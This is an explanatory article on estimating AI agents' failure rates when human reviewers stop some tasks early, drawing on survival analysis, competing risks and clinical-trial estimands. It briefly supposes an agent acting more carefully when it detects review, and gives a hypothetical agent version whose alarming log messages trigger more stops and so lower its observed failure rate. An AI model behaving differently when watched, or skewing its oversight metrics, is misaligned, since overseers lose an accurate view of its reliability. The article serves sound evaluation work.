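# Estimating failure rates when interventions stop cases before they end

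## What goes wrong when an intervention ends a case early?

When a reviewer stops an AI agent partway through a task, nobody finds out how the task would have ended. An AI agent is a program that does a job of many steps, such as repairing a piece of software, largely by itself, and its operator may have someone watch it who can stop it. Suppose the reviewer stops an agent that is about to delete a folder. The reviewer prevented a failure if the folder held a customer's only copy of some records, but not if it held temporary files that the agent was right to delete. The log entry is "stopped" in both cases, so anyone estimating how often the agent fails has to decide how to count it.

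This problem predates AI agents. When a safety driver takes the wheel of a self-driving car, no one sees what the car would have done next. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial cannot learn whether that person would have turned up in court. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) discusses this problem as "selective labels". Statisticians call such records right-censored, meaning they show only that the event had not happened when observation ended.

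A case is one unit, such as a task, a trip or a patient's treatment, that runs until it fails, finishes without failure or an intervention stops it. An interruption, or stop, is an intervention that ends a case before it fails or finishes on its own. The fate of an interrupted case is how it would have ended if nobody had intervened.

### Three quantities and how they fit together

The observed failure rate is the share of all cases observed to fail while the interventions are in force. An operator who wants to know how safe the system is with its reviewers needs this rate and can get it by counting.

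The uninterrupted failure rate is the share of all cases that would fail if nobody stopped any of them. It matters to anyone considering removing the reviewers or running the same agent somewhere without them. Nobody can count it directly, because we don't see how the interrupted cases would have ended.

The gap between the two rates depends on q, the share of interrupted cases that would have failed. q also partly reflects how well the reviewers choose which cases to stop. If q is 90%, nine in ten stops prevented a failure, whereas at 2% nearly all of them cut off work that was going fine. A low q doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers were careless, because people also stop agents for reasons that have little to do with failure. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, sometimes interrupt it because they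 already have enough help or want to change the requirements.

To connect the three, sort all cases into those that somebody stopped and those that nobody stopped, and ask how many in each pile would fail in a world without stops. The failures among the unstopped cases are already on record, and as a share of all cases they are the observed failure rate. The stopped cases contribute their own share of the total multiplied by q. Adding the two gives

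**uninterrupted rate = observed rate + share interrupted × q**

This is the law of total probability applied to stops. *Partial Identification* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2023) uses the same calculation for the chance that a house would sell, when sales are seen only for houses whose owners put them on the market. The chance for all houses is the share on the market times their known chance of sale, plus the share kept off the market times their unknown chance of sale.

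The identity depends on one condition, that the cases nobody stopped end the same way whether or not reviewers are present. If an agent works more carefully when it sees signs of review, or if users give it riskier jobs once they know someone is watching, the recorded failures are no longer the ones the same cases would produce without review. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, call the medical version of this condition "consistency" and list it among the three assumptions behind any estimate of how untreated patients would fare.

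### A thousand invented tasks

In this invented example, an agent receives 1,000 tasks, each with one, two or three stages. Reviewers stop tasks at the start of a stage, before the agent has done any of that stage's work. A task goes on to the next stage unless it is stopped, fails or finishes.

| Stage | Tasks entering | Stopped at the start | Failed | Finished without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
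| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 9 | 491 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 16 | 144 |
| 3 | 160 | 20 | 14 | 126 |
| All stages | 1,000 | 200 | 39 | 761 |

The share interrupted is 200/1,000, or 20%, and the observed failure rate is 39/1,000, or 3.9%. The identity therefore gives an uninterrupted rate of 3.9% + 20% × q. Each increase of ten percentage points in q adds 20 failed tasks and raises the uninterrupted rate by two percentage points.

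People who need a single figure from such a table usually treat the 200 stopped tasks in one of the following ways. None of these counts uses an explicit estimate of q, but each equals the uninterrupted rate at exactly one value of q.

| What happens to the stopped tasks | Calculation | Result | Correct as the uninterrupted rate only if |
|---|---|---|---|
| They count as non-failures | 39/1,000 | 3.9% | q = 0 |
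| They drop out of the count | 39/800 | 4.9% | q = 4.9% |
| They count as failures | 239/1,000 | 23.9% | q = 100% |

Quoting 3.9% as the agent's own failure rate assumes that none of the reviewers' 200 interventions prevented a failure, which is implausible because the reviewers are employed to prevent failures. The figure comes from counting stops as non-failures, the most tempting choice because no failure took place in those cases. It also depends on how many failures the reviewers catch. If they had caught 20 of the 39 tasks that failed, the observed rate would have been 1.9%, with the same agent on the same tasks.

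Medical researchers make the corresponding error when they ignore treatment that patients receive during a study and read the results as the risk of going untreated. If the treatment works, these estimates are too low, as *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a systematic review of cardiovascular studies, points out. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, describe how this error can affect patient care. Suppose doctors consistently treat a group of high-risk patients in time to prevent the adverse event. A program that learns a severity score from their records will give their symptoms a low score. If another hospital then uses only that score to decide whom to treat, it may leave such patients untreated. Removing an agent's reviewers because of its 3.9% figure would be the same mistake.

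Dropping the stopped tasks still requires an assumption about how they would have ended. The calculation 39/800 gives the failure rate among tasks that nobody stopped. Applying that rate to all 1,000 tasks assumes that the stopped tasks would have failed at the same rate, as if reviewers had chosen them at random. (In the identity, 3.9% + 20% × 4.9% comes to 4.9%.) The calculation also ignores when reviewers stopped the tasks, although a task stopped at the start of stage 3 has already survived two stages and a task stopped at the start of stage 1 has survived none.

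Counting every stop as a failure overestimates the failure rate, unless reviewers stop only cases that would have failed. The error is at least on the cautious side, which may be why the method appeals to people responsible for certification.

How effective the reviewers appear also depends on q, and the table is compatible with a q of either 50% or 5%. If q is 50%, they prevented 100 failures and missed 39, so they caught 72% of the tasks that were heading for failure. If q is 5%, they prevented 10 and missed the same 39, so they caught about 20%.

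### The same numbers as answers to other questions

Whether 3.9% and 23.9% are wrong depends on which risk they are meant to estimate. Van Geloven and colleagues distinguish four risks that a researcher may want to estimate when patients can start a treatment during follow-up, and three of them have a direct counterpart in the invented tasks. The risk that the event happens before any treatment starts corresponds to 3.9%. The risk of the event or the treatment, whichever comes first, corresponds to 23.9%, a sensible figure for an operator who wants to know how often the agent fails to finish a job unaided. The risk if treatment never started corresponds to the uninterrupted rate.

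The remaining option is the risk of the event regardless of treatment. For an agent, estimating this would require following each job after the stop to see whether it still went wrong once a person had taken over, and the table contains no such follow-up. The 4.9% does not match any of the four options.

The choice changes the estimates in real data. *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models* (Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues, 2022) used nationwide Dutch records of 22,251 hospital patients with Covid-19 and treated admission to intensive care as the intervention. For a 75-year-old man with two medical conditions, the estimated 28-day risk was 33% for death before any admission to intensive care, 40% for death under the usual care at the time, and 46% for death or admission. The paper also reviewed 33 published Covid-19 models and found that 21 were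 recommended by their developers for treatment decisions without an analysis suited to that purpose.

For the same man, Prosepe and colleagues estimated a 39% risk of death if nobody ever went to intensive care. That is one percentage point below the risk with intensive care available, which they acknowledge is implausible if intensive care saves lives. They attribute the result to information missing from the records, such as respiratory rate and oxygen saturation, which presumably influenced doctors' decisions about admission. A shortage of patients is very unlikely to be the cause.

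### Why a larger sample does not settle it

Two kinds of ignorance are at work in the example, and only one of them yields to more data of the same kind.

The ordinary kind of uncertainty is sampling error. With 39 failures in 1,000 tasks, a 95% confidence interval for the observed failure rate runs from roughly 2.7% to 5.1%. If the operator runs 100,000 tasks and the proportions hold, the interval shrinks to roughly 3.8% to 4.0%. With enough tasks, it can be made as narrow as needed.

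The operator cannot calculate q from the 100,000 tasks, because 20,000 were stopped and the operator doesn't know how any of those would have ended. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, makes the general point that a larger sample also brings more missing outcomes. Econometricians call a quantity identified when unlimited data of the kind collected, together with the stated assumptions, would determine a single value for it. The observed failure rate is identified, but the uninterrupted rate is not identified without some assumption about q.

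Two agents with very different uninterrupted failure rates can both produce the table above. Suppose the first agent's reviewers stop tasks more or less arbitrarily, and 10 of its 200 stopped tasks would have failed. The second agent's reviewers are excellent at picking out tasks that would fail, and 180 of its 200 stopped tasks would have failed. The uninterrupted failure rate is then 4.9% for the first agent and 21.9% for the second, more than four times as high. Collecting more data of the same kind need not distinguish them. Since q can lie anywhere between 0 and 100%, the data alone give only a range for the uninterrupted rate, and the ends of that range are the worst-case bounds.

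The distinction goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed to reason as if one already knew the full probability distribution of the observations, and then to ask what remained unknown. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, quotes him and adds the practical consequence that only stronger assumptions or a different kind of data can help. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of a survey in which some people decline to state their income. Interviewing more people won't reveal what the decliners earn, but administrative records might. For stopped tasks, the equivalent would be some way of finding out how some of them would have ended.

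A large sample can make matters worse by making a bad estimate look precise. Dropping the stopped tasks from the set of 100,000 gives a failure rate of 4.9%, with a confidence interval from 4.7% to 5.0%. If the second team reviewed the tasks, the true failure rate without interventions is 21.9%.

### What "left to run" has to mean

So far q has stood for the share of stopped cases that "would have failed", without specifying what would have happened in place of the stop. The same problem arises in clinical trials, where patients often switch treatments or take extra medication partway through. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), an international guideline for drug regulation, asks researchers who want to know what would have happened otherwise to spell out the scenario. Its example of unclear wording is "if the patient does not take additional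 medication", which could mean that none is available or that the patient is well enough not to need it.

The phrase "if the reviewer does not stop the task" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that there is no reviewer, or that the agent never does anything that would make a reviewer want to stop it. The second reading describes a different, better agent, so only the first is relevant to the uninterrupted failure rate.

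Even with the same agent, several scenarios are possible. Perhaps nobody stops the task, or the same reviewer stops it later. Van Geloven and colleagues mention a similar option, which is to ask what would happen if treatment began after a year. A different reviewer, with a different sense of what looks alarming, might also be on duty.

These give different answers. Suppose that, of the 100 tasks the reviewers stopped at the start of stage 1, 50 would fail if left alone, 10 in stage 1 and 40 in later stages. With no stops, the share that fails is 50%. If the reviewers instead wait until stage 2, the 10 early failures still happen, but the reviewers may stop some or all of the other 40 before they fail, so the share that fails could be anything from 10% to 50%. A new reviewer may also stop tasks that the old one let through, including some of the 39 that failed. The identity above then doesn't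 give the new failure rate, because it covers only the scenario in which nobody stops anything.

The uninterrupted failure rate is therefore the rate at which the same agent, with the same tasks and tools, would fail if no one stopped any case. Even this definition can be incomplete. ICH warns that the effect of a drug "if all subjects had been able to continue" is not well defined until someone has discussed the conditions under which they would have continued, and some agent tasks have the same problem. If a reviewer stops an agent that has been waiting an hour for a password nobody will supply, the case would not have ended on its own, so someone first has to set a time limit and decide whether reaching it counts as a failure.

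## How does survival analysis use cases that were cut short?

A stopped case still carries some information, because it had not failed by the time someone stopped it. For example, if a reviewer steps in after six hours, we know the agent worked that long without failing. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event such as a death or a breakdown, uses this information, which the simple counts above leave out.

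In a smaller example than the 1,000 tasks, ten identical devices are tested for 8 hours. Three fail, at 2, 4 and 7 hours. An engineer stops three more, at 3, 5 and 6 hours, and the other four are still running when the test ends. A device that is left alone can only fail or keep running, whereas an agent's task can also finish.

The engineer wants to know what share of the devices would fail within 8 hours if nobody stopped any. Counting the stopped devices as survivors gives 3/10, or 30%. Dropping them gives 3/7, or 43%.

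### Censored and truncated records

For the device stopped at 5 hours, the engineer knows only that its failure time is later than 5 hours. For the four still running at the end, the failure times are later than 8 hours. All seven records are right-censored, and the formulas below treat them the same way, whether a person stopped the device or the test ended.

Truncation is a different defect, in which some cases never enter the data. Suppose the factory runs every device for an hour, throws away those that break, and sends only the rest to the test. The engineer then has no record of the early failures and may not know how many there were. Borgan's encyclopedia entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* describes the usual remedy, which is to count a device only from the moment it comes under observation. The result then holds only for devices that survived the first hour. A log that opens a record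 for an AI agent only after its first ten minutes would likewise miss any agent that failed before then.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

The hazard is the chance that a case fails in the next interval, given that it is still running. The survival function, S(t), is the probability that a case runs past time t without failing. A case must survive each interval to reach the next, so S(t) is the product of one minus the hazard for every interval up to t. If the hazard is 10% in the first hour and 20% in the second, then 90% of cases survive the first hour and 80% of those survive the second, so S(2) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

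Kaplan and Meier (1958), in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, estimate each factor from whichever cases are under observation at the time. At each failure time, let r be the number of devices running just before it and d the number that fail. The estimated chance of surviving that moment is 1 − d/r. Stretches without a failure contribute a factor of 1, so they can be left out, and

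**S(t) = the product of (1 − d/r) over all failure times up to t**

| Hour | What happens | Running just before | Factor | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Failure | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 3 | Stop | 9 | | 90% |
| 4 | Failure | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 5 | Stop | 7 | | 79% |
| 6 | Stop | 6 | | 79% |
| 7 | Failure | 5 | 4/5 | 63% |
| 8 | Test ends | 4 | | 63% |

The estimated share that fails within 8 hours is 1 − (9/10)(7/8)(4/5), or 37%. The device stopped at 5 hours counts as surviving hours 2 and 4, and is no longer in the denominator by hour 7.

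Dropping the stopped devices raises the estimated failure rate because it removes only devices that hadn't failed and keeps every failure. An example from Kaplan and Meier shows how large the error can be. A laboratory tests 100 items for two years and another 1,000 for one year. In the first year, 70 of the first group and 750 of the second fail. In the second year, 15 of the remaining 30 in the first group fail. If the laboratory ignores the 250 items that were still working when their single year ended, estimated two-year survival is 15/850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Their method multiplies first-year survival in both groups combined (280/1,100) by second-year survival in the first group (15/30), which gives 12.7%.

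When a failure and a stop have the same recorded time, the analyst has to decide which came first. Kaplan and Meier put failures first. In the table of agent tasks, stops have to come first, because the reviewers stop tasks before the agent does any of that stage's work.

### Where the stopped devices' failures come from

The Kaplan–Meier figure of 37% corresponds to 3.7 failures among ten devices, although the engineer saw only three. The statistician Bradley Efron found a way of doing the calculation, in 1967, that shows where the other 0.7 comes from. As Borgan explains it, every device starts with an equal weight, here 0.1. Whenever someone stops a device, its weight is shared out equally among the devices still running:

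- At 2 hours a device fails with its original weight of 0.1.
- At 3 hours the engineer stops a device. Eight are still running, and each gains an eighth of 0.1, which brings its weight to 0.1125.
- At 4 hours a device fails with weight 0.1125.
- At 5 hours the engineer stops another, and the six still running go up to 0.13125 each.
- At 6 hours the same happens again, and the last five go up to 0.1575 each.
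- At 7 hours a device fails with weight 0.1575.

The failed devices' weights add up to 0.37 (0.1 + 0.1125 + 0.1575), the same answer as before. Later failures get larger weights because they also represent devices that the engineer had already stopped.

Tichy (2025) proves in *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* that the estimate is also an average over all the devices, in which each stopped device counts as a fraction of a failure. That fraction is the estimated risk of failure among the devices that kept running after it was stopped. Of the devices that ran past 3 hours, an estimated 1 − (7/8)(4/5) = 30% fail by 8 hours, so the device stopped at 3 hours counts as 0.3 of a failure. The other two stopped devices count as 0.2 each. Adding these to the three observed failures gives 3.7 failures in ten devices.

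In the identity above, q is the share of interrupted cases that would have failed. Kaplan–Meier implies that q is 0.7/3, or 23%, which gives a failure rate of 30% + 30% × 23% = 37%. The 23% is inferred entirely from the devices that the engineer did not stop, because nobody observed what would have happened to the others.

### What independent censoring means

This way of filling in the missing fates is justified if the censoring is independent, meaning that cases stopped at a given time had the same future risk as those that continued. In symbols, if T is the time at which a case would fail, then for every time s at which someone stops cases and every later time t,

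**P(T ≤ t | stopped at s) = P(T ≤ t | T > s)**

Overgaard and Hansen (2019), in *On the assumption of independent right censoring*, show that the Kaplan–Meier estimator works under a slightly weaker condition. With enough data, it converges to the true survival function if and only if the hazard among cases still under observation always equals the hazard that all cases would have had without stops. The devices stopped at 3 hours could then be somewhat worse than average after hour 5, as long as those stopped at 5 hours were better by enough to cancel out the difference. The overall estimate would be right even though the fractions for individual devices were wrong. It's hard to think of a practical reason why such errors would cancel, so in most applications the question is whether the stronger condition holds.

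That condition is believable if the engineer picked the three devices at random or needed the test bench for something else, but not if the engineer stopped them because they were overheating. If all three would have failed before the 8 hours were up, the true share is 60%, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is still 37%, and the error can't be detected from the recorded times.

The assumption can fail even if nobody is picking out bad cases. Kaplan and Meier give the example of a study of survival after an operation, where surgeons changed their technique five years before the analysis. Every patient who had the new technique has less than five years of follow-up, so the method estimates their later survival from patients who had the old one.

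### Failures per hour, and the cumulative hazard

A simpler calculation divides the number of failures by the total hours the devices ran. The three failed devices ran for 2 + 4 + 7 = 13 hours, the three stopped ones for 3 + 5 + 6 = 14, and the other four for 32, which makes 59 device-hours. The failure rate is 3/59, or about 0.051 per hour. Converting this rate into a risk over 8 hours requires assuming that the hazard is constant, so that a device in its eighth hour is as likely to fail as a new one. Survival then falls exponentially, and the share that fails within 8 hours is 1 − e^(−8 × 3/59), or 33%.

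Besides independent censoring, the estimate depends heavily on a second assumption, that the hazard is constant. Under this assumption, 59 devices running for one hour each are as informative as one device running for 59 hours. If the devices wear out, many short runs will show almost no failures and provide very little information about the eighth hour. The assumption also permits extrapolation. The same rate implies that 70% of devices would fail within 24 hours, although nobody ran a device for longer than 8.

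*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies a constant hazard to AI agents, measuring the length of a task by how long it takes a person. The data come from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from 2025, had a 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks and an 80% success rate on 15-minute tasks. If the hazard were constant, a 50% point at 59 minutes would put the 80% point at about 19 minutes, which is fairly close to the measured 15 minutes for such a crude model.

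The Nelson–Aalen estimator can be used to check whether the hazard is constant. It adds the terms d/r, whereas Kaplan–Meier multiplies the terms 1 − d/r. The sum estimates the cumulative hazard, which is the hazard accumulated up to a given time. For the ten devices it is 1/10 + 1/8 + 1/5 = 0.425. If the hazard is constant, a plot of this sum against time should be roughly straight. If the plot bends upwards, cases are becoming more likely to fail the longer they run. The devices accumulate 0.225 in the first four hours and 0.2 in the last four, which is close to straight, but three failures are too few to show a bend reliably.

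### How precise the estimate is

The usual measure of sampling error is Greenwood's formula, which gives the variance of the estimate as S(t)² times the sum of d/(r(r − d)) over the failure times. For the devices this is 0.63² × (1/90 + 1/56 + 1/20), or about 0.031, so the standard error is 18 percentage points. Borgan recommends calculating the confidence interval on a transformed scale, which works better in small samples. The resulting interval for the share that fails within 8 hours is 13% to 78%. With only ten devices, the sampling error is larger than the differences between 30%, 37% and 43%.

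More than half of that variance comes from the failure at 7 hours, when only five devices were running. Estimates generally become less reliable towards the end of the curve, because few cases remain and each failure changes the estimate a lot. In an eight-item example from Kaplan and Meier, one failure at 9.2 months, when two items are left, cuts estimated survival from 53% to 26%. The last item leaves observation at 12.1 months without failing, so after that the method gives only a range for survival, from 0 to 26%.

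A larger study has the same problem at later times. Borgan uses data on 138 men with liver cirrhosis who received a placebo in a Copenhagen trial. Estimated survival is 43% at five years (interval 34% to 52%) and 18% at ten years (interval 10% to 29%). The second interval is slightly wider in percentage points but much wider relative to the estimate, with an upper end nearly three times its lower end. No patient was followed for more than 13 years, so the mean survival time can't be estimated, and Borgan gives the median instead, which is 4.27 years.

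All these intervals assume independent censoring, but they provide little information about whether that assumption holds. Tichy observes that adding cases stopped before the first failure leaves the Kaplan–Meier estimate unchanged. If the engineer tests 1,000 more devices and stops them all after an hour, the estimate stays at 37% and the confidence interval doesn't change. But 1,003 of the 1,010 devices have now been stopped early, and what would have happened to them afterward is estimated from the other seven.

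### Failed human attempts at METR's tasks

In METR's work on AI agents, researchers considered this kind of analysis and decided against it. METR rates a model by its time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, and measures length by timing skilled people on the tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports 558 human attempts at the longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. For most of these tasks, the length is the geometric mean of only the successful times. *Think Fast* (2026) describes the same rule in METR's published task times, with the task creator's forecast used where nobody succeeded.

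The event here is success, and an attempt that someone abandons after three hours is right-censored: that person needed more than three hours. Suppose two people finish a task in 2 and 4 hours, and two others give up after 3 and 5. The geometric mean of the successes is 2.8 hours. The Kaplan–Meier curve first falls below one half at 4 hours, so the estimated median is 4. (The comparison is a reasonable one because, as Kwa and colleagues note, the times are roughly log-normal, and for a log-normal distribution the geometric mean estimates the median.)

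The difference can be much larger on long tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (abstractapplic, 2025) points out that people could drop tasks they were making no progress on, and that most attempts ended within eight hours. A task that takes anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would then look about as long as one that takes anywhere from 1 to 100. If all times in each range are equally likely, the successes within eight hours would average 4.5 hours for both tasks, while the true averages are 5.5 and 50.5 hours.

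In a note that METR published in January 2026, a main author on the time-horizon paper agrees that reading a failed attempt of X hours as "longer than X" would increase the measured task lengths. The reason given for leaving failures out is that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Kwa and colleagues write that some people lacked the expertise and others gave up for unclear reasons, perhaps boredom. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or quit early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Collecting enough attempts to plot success against time for every task would also have been difficult.

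This reason applies better to some failures than to others. METR doesn't want to measure how long a task takes someone without the right expertise, so leaving that attempt out makes sense. But if someone competent got bored after three hours, their boredom may have little to do with how much longer the task would have taken. If so, the censoring is close to independent, and survival analysis can use those three hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, especially long ones, and so understates what the models can do. Survival analysis might not remove all of that error, since people who quit because they were stuck would probably have needed longer than those who carried on.

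## What changes when a case can end in more than one way?

An agent's task, unlike the devices on the test bench, can finish, and then it can no longer fail. Suppose a reviewer stops one task after its first stage and another task finishes at the same point. Neither has failed, but we know the finished task's outcome, whereas the stopped one might have failed if it had continued.

Finishing is a competing event because it makes a later failure impossible. The standard examples are medical. A man who has died of cardiovascular disease, for instance, cannot go on to die of prostate cancer (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018, *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*). If we treat him as censored, as if he might still die of the cancer later, we answer a different question from the one most people have in mind.

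### Adding up failures stage by stage

When a case can end in several ways, each ending has its own hazard. The cause-specific hazard of failure is the chance that a case fails in the next interval, given that it has not yet ended in any way. In the table of 1,000 tasks, the agent works on 900 tasks in stage 1, 320 in stage 2 and 140 in stage 3, after the reviewers make their stops. Of these, 9, 16 and 14 fail, so the hazards of failure are 1%, 5% and 10%.

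The cumulative incidence of failure is the probability of having failed by a given time. To fail in stage 2, a task first has to reach stage 2, which means that it neither failed nor finished in stage 1. This gives

**cumulative incidence of failure = the sum over stages of (chance of still running when the stage begins) × (hazard of failing in that stage)**

This is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which dates from 1978. The chance that a task is still running is estimated from the tasks that nobody stopped. Of the 900 tasks the agent worked on in stage 1, 400 went on to stage 2. Of the 320 it worked on in stage 2, half went on to stage 3.

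| Stage | Chance of still running | Hazard of failing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 400/900 = 44.4% | 5% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 400/900 × 1/2 = 22.2% | 10% | 2.2% |
| Total | | | 5.4% |

The same sum for finishing comes to 94.6%. The two add up to 100% because without stops every task would either fail or finish.

A rate of 5.4% means about 54 failures in 1,000 tasks. The operator saw 39, and the other 15 are estimated failures among the 200 stopped tasks. A task stopped at the start of stage 1 counts as 5.4% of a failure, and one stopped at the start of stage 2 or 3 counts as 10%. That makes q 7.7%, which is higher than the 4.9% implied by dropping the stopped tasks, because half of the stopped tasks had already reached the riskier stages.

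Like Kaplan–Meier, the method assumes independent censoring. If the reviewers are at all able to spot tasks that are about to go wrong, 7.7% and 5.4% are both too low.

### Censoring the finished tasks by mistake

It's easy to censor the finished tasks along with the stopped ones by accident. This happens when an analyst marks each task as "failed" or "did not fail" and then runs a Kaplan–Meier analysis. The result is 1 − (0.99)(0.95)(0.90), or 15.4%, nearly three times the Aalen–Johansen estimate.

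The 15.4% rate implies 154 failures. The operator saw 39 of these, and about 29 more are estimated failures among the stopped tasks. The remaining 86 are assigned to tasks that had already finished without failing. For example, the 491 tasks that finished in stage 1 are counted as if they had continued through stages 2 and 3, where 14.5% of them would fail. The 15.4% is therefore the failure rate that would apply if no task could finish early and every task had to get through all three stages.

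The 15.4% figure might apply more narrowly, as an estimate of how often a job that needs all three stages would fail. That requires long jobs to be no riskier in their early stages than short ones, and the table doesn't show whether they are.

Hospital researchers have a version of this problem when they study how long patients take to recover, because some patients die first. *How to handle mortality when investigating length of hospital stay* (Brock, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) examines two common shortcuts, leaving out the patients who died and right-censoring them as the worst outcome. It warns that such shortcuts can produce conflicting conclusions from the same data.

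### Stops as another kind of ending

Suppose the analyst now counts a stop as an ending in its own right, alongside failing and finishing. The chance that a task reaches stage 1 and gets past the reviewers is 90%. For stage 2 it is 32%, and for stage 3 it is 14%. Multiplying by the same hazards gives

0.90 × 1% + 0.32 × 5% + 0.14 × 10% = 3.9%

If being stopped counts as one of the ways a task can end, no task is censored, so the estimator is the observed failure rate, which comes from counting the tasks that failed. It requires no assumption about what the stopped tasks would have done.

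The same estimator and the same data have now produced both 3.9% and 5.4%, and both are calculated correctly. The 3.9% holds as long as the current reviewers keep their habits. The 5.4% estimates what the failure rate would be if no cases were stopped, assuming the stops were independent of failure.

Young and colleagues build this choice into their definition of censoring. The researcher first specifies the outcome of interest and any events to be treated as if they could not happen. An event then counts as censoring if it leaves that outcome unknown. If the question is how often tasks would fail without stops, a stop is a censoring event. If the question is how often tasks fail with reviewers in place, a stop is not censoring, because a stopped task will never fail and its outcome is therefore known. A finished task has a known outcome under either question.

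They also point out that it has to be possible to describe how the unwanted event would be removed. Nobody can run a study in which patients cannot die of other causes. A hospital could delay some discharges, but keeping every recovered patient in bed is unrealistic. Imagining a case without the reviewers' stops is unusually reasonable by this standard, because an operator could run the same agent without reviewers, at least in a sandbox where failures do no harm. It is harder to say how anyone would prevent a finished task from finishing.

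Drug regulators have a similar rule. ICH separates missing data from "intercurrent events," which happen after treatment begins and affect either the meaning or the existence of later measurements. If a patient switches to another drug, which is an intercurrent event, the researchers have to decide what question they are asking. If the trial ends before the patient has had the outcome, the question is already clear but the data are incomplete. For an agent, a reviewer's stop is an intercurrent event, while the outcome of a task still running when someone exports the log is missing data.

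ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to the reviewers' stops, four of them lead back to the four risks that van Geloven and colleagues distinguish, and the principal stratum strategy adds another question:

| Strategy | Question about the invented tasks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How many jobs go wrong, whether or not a reviewer steps in? | Unknown, because nobody followed the jobs after a stop |
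| Hypothetical | How many tasks would fail if nobody stopped any? | 5.4%, if stops were independent of failure |
| Composite variable | How many tasks either fail or get stopped? | 23.9% |
| While on treatment | How many tasks fail before anyone stops them? | 3.9% |
| Principal stratum | Among tasks that these reviewers would let run, how many fail? | 4.9% |

The last row shows a legitimate use for 39/800, the figure from dropping the stopped tasks. It works for one agent with one set of reviewers, but it is risky for comparing agents. ICH warns that patients who have an intercurrent event on a new drug often differ from those who have one on the control treatment. Similarly, the tasks that reviewers let through with one agent may be harder or easier than those they let through with another.

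An analyst can use different strategies for different stops. ICH allows researchers to handle an event according to the reason for it, provided the reason is recorded accurately. If a user stops an agent because it has already helped enough, the job is arguably finished, so the analyst could count that stop as a finish. A stop by an alarmed reviewer would still be censored.

### How more stops can look like fewer failures

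Treating stops as an ending causes problems when comparing two agents, or two versions of one agent. Suppose a new version does the same work but fills its log with alarming messages. At each stage, reviewers now stop twice the share of tasks they did before (20%, 40% and 25%). The agent's hazards of failing and finishing are unchanged when reviewers let it work.

In 1,000 tasks, the new version fails 8 times in stage 1, about 11 times in stage 2 and 8 times in stage 3. Its observed failure rate is 2.7%, compared with 3.9% for the old version, even though it is no better at the tasks. The cumulative incidence of failure fell because fewer tasks ran long enough to fail. When stopped tasks are treated as censored, both versions have an estimated failure rate of 5.4%.

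Young and colleagues describe a hypothetical prostate cancer drug that instantly kills every patient through heart disease. Nobody taking it would die of prostate cancer, so it would appear to protect against prostate cancer death.

One trial randomly assigned men with prostate cancer to estrogen or a placebo. Of the 125 men on high-dose estrogen, 26 died of prostate cancer and 63 of other causes. Of the 127 on placebo, 35 died of prostate cancer and 54 of other causes, so each group had 89 deaths in total. After five years, the estimated risk of prostate cancer death with estrogen was 0.76 to 0.78 times the risk with placebo, depending on the method. For other deaths, the ratio was 1.19 to 1.28.

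This comparison measures what Young and colleagues call the total effect, which includes any protection that comes from dying of something else first. They also estimated the direct effect, which is the effect if nobody died of other causes, and the ratio moved to between 0.91 and 0.98. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore have come from deaths from other causes. But the evidence is weak, because all the confidence intervals include 1 and the direct effect estimate relies on the assumption that a few characteristics measured at the start account for everything that links the two kinds of death.

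They advise reporting the effect on the competing event as well. For the two versions of the agent, that means giving the share of tasks stopped (20% and 37%) next to the failure rates (3.9% and 2.7%), so that readers can see the comparison is suspect.

### Two kinds of regression

Analysts usually fit one of two common kinds of regression to estimate how a task's characteristics affect failure. A cause-specific Cox regression models the hazard of failure among cases that are still running, so cases that have finished or that someone has stopped leave the denominator. It multiplies a baseline hazard by a constant factor for each characteristic. For example, tasks involving a database might have twice the hazard of other tasks at every stage.

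Fine and Gray's 1999 model also multiplies a baseline by a constant factor, but it uses the subdistribution hazard. This is the chance of failing in the next interval among all cases that have not yet failed, including those that have already ended in another way. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen note in *On the relation between the cause‐specific hazard and the subdistribution rate* (2020) that many people find this unnatural, since a case that has ended another way is not going to fail.

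The advantage of subdistribution hazards is that they connect directly to cumulative incidence. For the original version of the agent, counting both finishes and stops as competing events, they are 9/1,000, 16/991 and 14/975. Subtracting each from one and multiplying the results gives 961/1,000, so the cumulative incidence of failure is 3.9%. Putter and colleagues link the subdistribution hazard to the cause-specific hazard with a "reduction factor", the proportion of cases in Fine and Gray's denominator that have not yet had a competing event. In stage 2, the agent is still working on 320 of the 991 tasks that have not failed, or 32%. Multiplying this by the cause-specific hazard of 5% gives the subdistribution hazard of 1.6%, or 16/991.

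The two regressions give different results for the version with the alarming log messages. Its cause-specific hazard of failure equals the old version's at every stage, so the ratio is 1. Its subdistribution hazard is lower than the old version's, with ratios of 0.89 in stage 1, 0.67 in stage 2 and 0.57 in stage 3. A Fine–Gray regression would combine these into a single ratio below 1, and a careless reader could conclude that alarming messages make an agent less likely to make mistakes.

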